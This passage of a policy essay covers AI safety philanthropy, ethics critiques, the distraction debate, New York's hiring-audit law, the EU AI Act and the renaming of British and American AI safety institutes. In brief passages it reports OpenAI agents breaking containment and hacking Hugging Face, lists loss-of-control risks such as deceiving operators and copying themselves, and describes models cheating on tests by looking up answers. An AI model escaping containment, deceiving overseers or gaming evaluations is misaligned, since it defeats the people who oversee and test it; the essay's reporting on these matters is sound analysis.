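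Small differences in definition change these totals greatly. The bulletin lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving for 2025, while the funder's own page lists $351 million. For 2024, a public dataset of events in the field's history lists $28 million, a sixth of the funder's figure, because it covers a narrower category of technical safety research.

That dataset, which covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, suggests that money and research interest often move separately. Annual safety papers rose from 351 in 2021 to 2,191 in 2024, while Open Philanthropy's spending in the narrower category fell from $81.7 million to $28 million. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, attracted 37 times as much attention as its $1 million in listed grants would predict. Donors therefore appear not to have decided what people studied, though the dataset records only what its compiler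 found, in more detail for recent years, and measures attention by searching for keywords. It also leaves out what companies spend on their own staff. Anthropic has published much of the leading work on interpretability, so the $1 million is a poor measure of what that work cost.

The number of papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time every commercial chatbot developer used such methods. Safety researchers had helped develop the technique, but others in machine learning adopted it because it made better products, so philanthropy can explain little of the increase.

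### What critics say the field left out

Critics from AI ethics object that this community decided what counts as a safety problem. Ahmed points out that long before the community existed, researchers were studying hiring programs that favour certain candidates and face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person. These failures harm people, so they would be safety problems in any ordinary sense of the word.

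Ahmed also worries about officials' limited time. She argues that an executive order that treats computing power like a weapons supply takes energy away from more practical regulation. If she means the October 2023 order, the example is only partly convincing, because that order's definition of red teaming explicitly covered discriminatory output. Civil society groups that distrust the safety community have told her that it has a monopoly on how people think about the future, and that they are too busy describing what is going wrong now to offer their own vision of it.

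Companies pay data workers to write malicious prompts, and the red-teaming studies describe the psychological harm of this work. Meanwhile, an alignment researcher at Anthropic might earn $400,000, and other people work on the same problem unpaid because they hope to save the world. Ahmed doubts that either group's work helps others as much as its members believe.

Criticism about power goes further because it concerns who can speak at all. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the issue of *First Monday* in which Ahmed's paper appeared. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports their argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Ahmed adds that because safety researchers accept that companies will keep selling AI everywhere, they seldom ask where people could do without it.

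Some safety funders do want to restrict AI. According to the bulletin, Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours speed limits on development, liability laws and off-switches. But his fund gave about $35 million in 2025, a tenth of Coefficient Giving's total. That fits Ahmed's observation that people who want to stop development are not especially well funded.

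The criticism that existential risk research neglects outside expertise has the best evidence, because effective altruists admit the problem themselves. One told Taillandier and colleagues that the main advocates of the movement's causes had no professional background in them and were all self-taught. Some of Ahmed's colleagues in computer science complain that safety researchers neglect systems engineering, which has kept aircraft safe for decades by studying each system in its setting. Ahmed, whose own research has mostly been on China, thinks safety researchers also draw selectively on geopolitics. Engineers already knew a lot about preventing accidents in 2015, even if Karnofsky is right that nobody was an expert on superintelligence then.

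The critics don't all want the same correction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes the dangers to poorer countries. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage before large language models existed. It also objects to wealthy countries treating extinction as the most important risk while remaining ignorant of actual suffering elsewhere.

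### The distraction argument

Critics often combine these complaints into the causal claim that talk about extinction distracts people from harm that is already happening. The claim is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an interviewee who thought that vivid thought experiments in books about superintelligence made the topic easy to discuss, but did not make it the greatest risk. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Even the Future of Life Institute has used a version of the argument. When it announced its grants in 2015, just as a new Terminator film came out, its president Max Tegmark said that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

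*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a gap in each step of the argument that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. Critics say, for example, that the warnings increase hype and investment, and that hype draws attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings. More investment also need not reduce concern about present harms, and companies have shown strong interest in harms that could damage their brands. The argument that technology executives use talk of extinction to avoid regulation is stronger, since executives who promote self-regulation could certainly distract from current problems. Critics would still need to show that talk of extinction gave those executives their influence.

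The philosopher Huw Price, former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to the *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to justify precautions. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses extinction as speculative, but it doesn't help an official who has time for only one meeting choose between face recognition and superintelligence.

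Some work might reduce both the current harms of AI and existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of information may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. If so, somebody who cares only about extinction has a reason to fund work on misinformation. The paper doesn't estimate how large these effects are, so a donor can't use it to decide how much of the budget to move.

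### Experiments on public concern

One part of the distraction argument, that people who read about extinction worry less about present harms, is fairly easy to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. All participants were American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. They read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in tone.

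The participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the *p*-value, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
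| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made readers more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm was more likely.

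Only one result supports the critics. In the May experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and judging by the published *p*-value, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The two results differ by more than expected by chance, possibly because each May participant rated only one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them.

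This is good evidence that worry about one danger doesn't simply push out worry about another. But the participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics are concerned with years of coverage. The comparison also left out the most obvious form of distraction, which is that a newspaper running a story about extinction could drop one about a biased benefits system. The control group read no headlines, so nobody in the experiment lost a story about present harms.

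Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure how donors, universities or governments spend their money. A foundation could spend its whole budget on preventing extinction even in a country where most people worry about deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

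### Who was neglected, and who lost the money

Safety researchers have long said that the risks they study are the neglected ones. According to Ahmed, people at 80,000 Hours argued that everybody worked on ethics and nobody on existential risk. This was partly true in 2015, when Open Philanthropy described the Future of Life Institute's competition as the first formal call for proposals in the field. It is much less true now. In the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller analysed, slightly more authors wrote purely about safety than purely about ethics. Coefficient Giving still describes the problems it funds as neglected, though it could fairly reply that spending should be compared with the size of the danger rather than with the budget for fairness research.

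Funding figures for AI fairness are scattered, and most include other subjects. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and others started a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI that year. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon announced a joint $20 million programme on fairness in AI, the same amount as the NSF's later programme on safe learning systems. In 2025 ten American foundations announced that they would spend $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public. That is about $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

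These sums suggest that philanthropists now give far more to safety than to fairness, and that the gap has grown. They leave out professors' salaries and what companies spend on their own teams, which might change the comparison in either direction.

Growth in safety funding doesn't show that fairness researchers lost money, because Moskovitz and Tuna were not choosing between research on extinction and research on biased hiring software. Effective altruists started with global poverty and tropical diseases, and many of their organisations later moved to AI. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier and colleagues that counting vast numbers of future lives made malaria nets and deworming pills look like a poor use of money. If existential risk research took funds from anyone, it was probably from patients with malaria or intestinal worms, whom both sides seldom mention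 when they discuss the dispute. These patients may not have lost much lately, since Coefficient Giving says it is also increasing its spending on global health in 2026.

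## How bias audits turned a fairness problem into a compliance duty

Fairness researchers have received much less philanthropic money than AI safety researchers, but lawmakers took up their concerns earlier. In July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 began to require employers to have some of their hiring software audited every year for race and sex bias. The law turned a concern about injustice into a task that a compliance department could finish by hiring an auditor and posting the results. Few employers appear to have done this, and nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law.

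### Gender Shades

The best-known measurement of bias in AI is *Gender Shades*, which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries to test programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender. Each program was right about nine times in ten overall, but the error rates differed by gender and skin tone. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

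The errors were partly a technical problem, because the standard collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. But Buolamwini and Gebru also treated them as a matter of justice and power. Police were already using face recognition, and the people most exposed to its mistakes had little say in who built it or what it was for. In this view, a more accurate program may not be the right remedy, since it is also better at surveillance.

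Later audits found similar gaps. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies in the first study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, but that software from Amazon, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% of them. The same year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used language models to match CVs to job descriptions, varying the names on the CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%.

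### The impact ratio

Laurie Cumbo, the council member who sponsored Local Law 144, wanted to curb unjust hiring. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, trace the law to a longer campaign by civil rights advocates, who had first wanted the city to regulate its own algorithms. The measurement it requires, however, comes from American employment law rather than from research on face recognition. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate *s* and divides it by the highest rate of any group:

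$$\text{impact ratio of group } g=\frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}$$

Suppose that 400 people apply for jobs at an invented company.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

Comparing all the women with all the men gives a ratio of 0.85, and so does comparing all the Black applicants with all the white ones. Only the combined categories show how badly the Black women did. *Gender Shades* showed the same problem in software that classifies faces. The law requires auditors to report combinations of race and sex, but it doesn't cover age or disability.

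Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the invented company could post its 0.70 and keep using the software, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws.

The impact ratio also differs from what Buolamwini and Gebru measured. They counted mistakes, which requires knowing the right answers. The ratio compares the shares of people selected from each group, whether or not they were the right people. A program that picked the best 50 of 100 men and a random 50 of 100 women would get a perfect 1.0.

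Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

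### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own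 decisions. When Wright's team contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Another firm said it had complied by not using its tools for New York jobs.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has no tool to audit, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

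Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500 in fines, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a posted ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Such decisions would help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright's team collected were below 0.8, when auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold.

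*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, 116 audits published by November 2024, and finds that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright's nine low ratios in 386, which came from 13 reports with about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of all reports of that length will contain at least one.

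Both figures are based on applicants whose race and sex the auditor knew, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some people. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that these applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

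Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Another audit's test data gave every group the same selection rate. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, although the law sets no passing standard.

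### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. The DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

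The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from lists of companies that had published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Employers that published nothing weren't on the lists, so they were less likely to attract the city's attention than those that had tried to comply.

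The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a way of finding violations without complaints. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department could.

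### Edelman's theory

In *Working Law*, the sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman (2016) argues that a law against discrimination can end up as paperwork. American civil rights law is broad and ambiguous, so managers had to work out what it required. They adopted anti-discrimination policies, personnel manuals and diversity training, and nearly every company now has measures like these. Judges then began to treat such measures as signs of fair treatment without checking whether they worked. Companies' own idea of compliance had become part of the law they were supposed to comply with, which Edelman calls legal endogeneity.

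The evidence for the last step comes from court records. *When organizations rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred in this way more often over time. They deferred most when the people suing had little power and when the case depended on something about the organisation that a judge could not observe.

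*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules left it largely to auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits, who disagreed about who counts as an auditor and whether an auditor may also give advice. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the American population. An interviewee said that job candidates' needs were "so different from the needs of an enterprise" and that the firm cared about candidates but had no obligation to satisfy candidates and enterprises at the same time.

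The employers' behaviour fits Edelman's account less well. In the cases Edelman studied, a policy was cheap and helped a company in court, so almost every company adopted one. A posted audit can hurt a company in court, and most employers in Wright's sample did not post one. A judge can also examine a published impact ratio more easily than a company's culture.

There is little sign yet that courts have accepted the companies' version, which would be the last step. The nearest equivalent is the DCWP's review of the 32 companies, in which officials read the posted audits and were nearly always satisfied. But the Comptroller then rejected their conclusions, and the department was short of staff, so the review is weak evidence that anyone's idea of the law had changed.

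Politics explains much of the law's narrow scope. In comments on the draft rules, makers of hiring software asked for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil society groups warned that "substantially assist" would let employers exempt themselves, but the phrase stayed. Some of Groves's co-authors had submitted comments on the critics' side, but the comments are public, so readers can check them. One from October 2022, on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), was a request to remove data analytics and statistical modelling from the definition. That request failed, so the industry did not get everything it wanted. The law is also narrow because the city can regulate employers in New York but not a software company in another state.

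The compliance frame comes more from what employers had to do once they accepted that the law applied. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) summarizes the duty as getting an audit and giving the required notices. An employer could do both without changing whom it hired.

### What a weak duty can build

Defenders of the law can reply that even a weak duty creates a workforce and records that a stronger one will need. One auditor told Groves's team, "Without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." Another said the audits had got clients thinking about responsible AI and had left each company with a single document about its AI system. Several auditors also offered clients help with data management or ethics training. *Auditing the Audits* was possible only because employers had published something, and the Comptroller's staff used the lists researchers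 had compiled.

Auditors can also ask for more than the law does. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors, argues that a purely mathematical test misses much of the harm from biased software, and it adds sections on governance and risk assessment to the required calculation. Legal scholars have made a similar point about Edelman's theory. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' versions of compliance do not always damage equality at work, although market pressures often cause them to. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic measures might become effective.

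Nobody knows whether New York's audits have changed employers' attitudes or made hiring fairer. The auditors who describe a change in their clients' attitudes also sell services beyond the audits, and some find that work more lucrative. Researchers cannot easily check whether hiring has become fairer. They found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had overwritten the old report with the new one.

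### The European Union certifies a product

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of the responsibility on the company that develops a system. It bans a few uses, including most software that claims to read employees' emotions. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, it follows the EU's method for regulating toys and lifts. Before selling the product, the developer must assess its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight, declare that the product conforms to the law and attach the CE mark.

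| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | The employer | The developer |
| Who checks | An independent auditor, every year | The developer itself, before sale |
| Minimum level of fairness | None | No number in the Act |
| What the public can see | A summary on the employer's website | An entry in an EU database |
| What a rejected applicant can do | Complain to the city | Complain to a national authority and ask the employer for an explanation |

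In New York, auditors had to persuade software companies to hand over data, and an employer that found bias had no way to fix the product. Placing the duty on developers solves this problem, and Groves and colleagues recommend that future laws put duties on the companies that make the tools.

But the Act describes its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. A developer that follows these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so it has good reason to spend its compliance budget on following them and documenting that it did. Edelman describes companies' practices gradually becoming part of the law, whereas the EU openly asks a committee of specialists to say what the law requires in practice.

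Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. How much inequality to tolerate in a hiring tool is a political question, and they argued that standards bodies are poorly suited to settle it, because companies can devote far more time and expertise to standards work than civil society groups can. They also pointed out that the draft gave people affected by AI no right to complain. Legislators later added one, along with a right to an explanation of some decisions.

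Rights advocates still see large omissions. In 2023 more than a hundred organisations campaigned against a clause that lets developers decide a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. The final Act keeps a version of this clause, but a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. This rule should cover most software that ranks job applicants. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights, but most private employers do not have to. The Act also excludes military AI.

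Certifying a product reveals little about any one decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that examines decisions individually and sends suspicious ones to a person for review. Its designers think this approach fits both New York's ratios and the EU's rules for hiring software. An applicant would probably find an audit of individual decisions more useful than a ratio for the whole pool, but neither law requires one.

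The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had come into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the delay, it said that the standards were not ready. This problem followed from the decision to regulate AI as a product, because developers had been told to expect standards that would explain how to comply. The reasons were also political, since European companies had been asking for lighter rules and the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive. Discrimination in hiring remains illegal in the meantime, but rejected applicants have to find evidence of it without the records that the Act would have required.

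### Which harms American states list

American state governments also tend to put bias high on their lists of AI risks. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports of 18 state committees on AI with 65 documents from a research database of AI risks. Half of the state reports mentioned that AI works less well for some groups than for others, versus 17% of the research documents. None of the state reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research documents.

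Both differences are too large to be due to chance. Some of the smaller ones are less certain. For example, half of the state reports cited a lack of transparency as a concern, compared with a third of the research documents. Migineishvili and colleagues present the research documents as representing research on how people interact with computers. But the database's compilers chose documents that classify AI risks, which are likely to mention more kinds of danger than a committee's report on what a state should do.

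The committees' remedies resemble the audit laws. Texas and Illinois proposed risk assessments, and many states wanted training in how to use AI. Migineishvili and colleagues complain that the reports reduce bias to a fault that a model assessment can find, and hardly consider using less AI. Only one of the 18 reports mentioned a loss of human agency, and three mentioned the concentration of power, which is much closer to the concern Buolamwini and Gebru raised.

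The people the committees consulted may be part of the reason. Of 35 outside participants in New Jersey, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. But the committees' instructions could explain as much. Eleven of the 18 committees had economic growth among their aims and ten had better government services, so a recommendation to avoid AI would have fit those aims poorly. States are also more directly responsible for hiring and public benefits than for weapons or superintelligence. All 18 reports came out before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a committee meeting today would find it harder to leave out systems that act against their developers' wishes.

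## Government AI safety institutes turn to security

American state committees put bias high on their lists of AI risks, but the British and American governments have taken it off the agendas of the national institutes that test advanced AI. In 2025 both governments also removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names. The British institute stopped working on bias but kept studying AI systems that might escape human control, so critics who saw the changes as a retreat from safety work were mostly wrong about Britain. The American institute changed more, and now also has to help American companies compete abroad.

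### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million. It was first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. That November ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Their plan, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four things to test:

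- Misuse: whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack, spread disinformation or make a chemical or biological weapon.
- Societal impacts: bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- Safeguards: whether attackers could get around a model's restrictions or steal it.
- Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene.

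Companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily. It was not a regulator and could not block a release, and it did not intend to certify any system as safe.

Ministers argued that only governments could run the national security tests. A tester checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent has to know which steps amateurs fail at and whether the chatbot's advice on those steps is right. Much of that knowledge is secret. A good list of test questions has to stay secret too, because it would show readers which steps are hard.

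The government also promised to keep the taskforce's annual budget at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the main concerns. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

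Hogarth was partly right, since three of the institute's four original priorities clearly bear on security. But the fourth was societal impacts, so giving up bias was a real change. Freedom of speech had not been a priority, which means ministers were ruling out something the institute had never set out to do.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The department had opened that competition in 2023 with up to £400,000, far less than the taskforce's £100 million. Kyle also wrote that Britain could not ignore risks that come "from the models themselves", so he evidently still wanted the institute to work on loss of control, which the press release had not mentioned.

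### The American institute becomes a standards centre

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to an American AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In the institute's 2024 strategy, the department set out the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, wanted societies that uphold human rights to write the rules for AI.

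On 3 June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but that the centre would ensure their products were secure. Carvao (2025), in a commentary for Harvard's Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

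In his statement, Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The word "demonstrable" sets a standard of evidence. A tester can demonstrate a cyberattack by carrying one out on a practice network, but in 2025 the evidence for loss of control consisted mainly of forecasts and artificial experiments. This is a weaker reason to leave out loss of control now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of their containment and hacked another company.

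By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration had started to call AI "Super Intelligence". In November 2026 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the three "demonstrable" risks, along with foreign AI systems that might contain backdoors, the state of international competition, and "U.S. dominance" of technical standards.

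Its budget is hard to determine. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post from the company Granted AI, gives a figure of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. Even that total is less than a sixth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

In the table, the American starting point is the October 2023 order, which set out the risks that the government wanted tested.

| Risk | Britain, 2023 | Britain since February 2025 | United States, 2023 | United States since June 2025 |
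|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Included | Kept | Included | Kept |
| Cyberattack | Included | Kept | Included | Kept |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept, in Kyle's letter | Included | Dropped from the list |
| Bias | Included | Dropped | Included | Dropped from the list |
| Freedom of expression | Not a priority | Ruled out | Not a priority | Not listed |
| Other societal effects | Included | Not mentioned | Mostly left to other agencies | Not listed |
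| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime only | Added | Not a priority | Not listed |
| Rival countries' AI systems | Not a priority | No special focus | Not a priority | Added |

The British change looks even smaller given the institute's own definitions. In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. Stopping a chatbot from helping a poisoner is safety work under those definitions. Kyle was using "security" to mean national security, which covers serious threats to a country from any source. Most of the institute's stated concerns fell outside the work a computer security specialist might expect to do, such as defending servers.

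### Who set the agenda

The British institute recruited from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, while Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, worked on societal impacts. Intelligence officials were also involved from the beginning. The taskforce's advisory board, which the institute inherited, included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

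Politics explains fairly well what the two institutes dropped. If these recruits had decided on the turn to security, we would expect them to have arrived before the agenda changed. But in both countries a minister announced the change within months of a change of government. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* notes that the British government had also declined to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI in Paris in the week of the renaming. The government announced the new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

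The recruits may explain more of why Britain kept its research on loss of control. People who had joined to do that work were still there after the speech in Munich, and Kyle did not tell them to stop. In the United States, the agenda came before the recruits. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to help deliver President Trump's AI Action Plan as federal employees or guest researchers.

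The American centre has since moved closer to the president's staff. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, in about April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre leads only unclassified tests, while the NSA's director sets the standard for classified ones.

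### Did the new names remove safety?

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted the British institute's renaming to mean it had abandoned safety. Yet Meyer also notes that the institute's original aims included work on chemical and biological weapons, which it clearly had not abandoned. *Computing* expected the institute to drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

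The institute's record since then doesn't fit that prediction. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, with several partners, for research on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. In December 2026 it reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee. This would be a problem even if nobody attacked or misused a model, so it belongs to safety in the narrow sense. The institute also kept some of its work on societal effects, including a study of nearly 77,000 people that measured how well chatbots change political opinions.

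The institute has moved from Kyle's old department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page gives the institute's mission as providing governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", wording that would have suited it equally well under its old name.

The American record is more mixed. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* has covered contests to attack AI models, which is a security topic, but also ways that models cheat on tests. For instance, a model might find the answer online instead of doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. The centre has a practical reason to study cheating, because a test of a model's ability to hack computers is useless if the model looked up the solution. So at least one safety problem has stayed on the agenda as a measurement problem.

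But CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Only the last two are about preventing harm. In 2025, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* had described the renamed centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission, which was accurate for tests of dangerous capabilities but is a poor description of the centre's duties in 2026.

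### The White House accord

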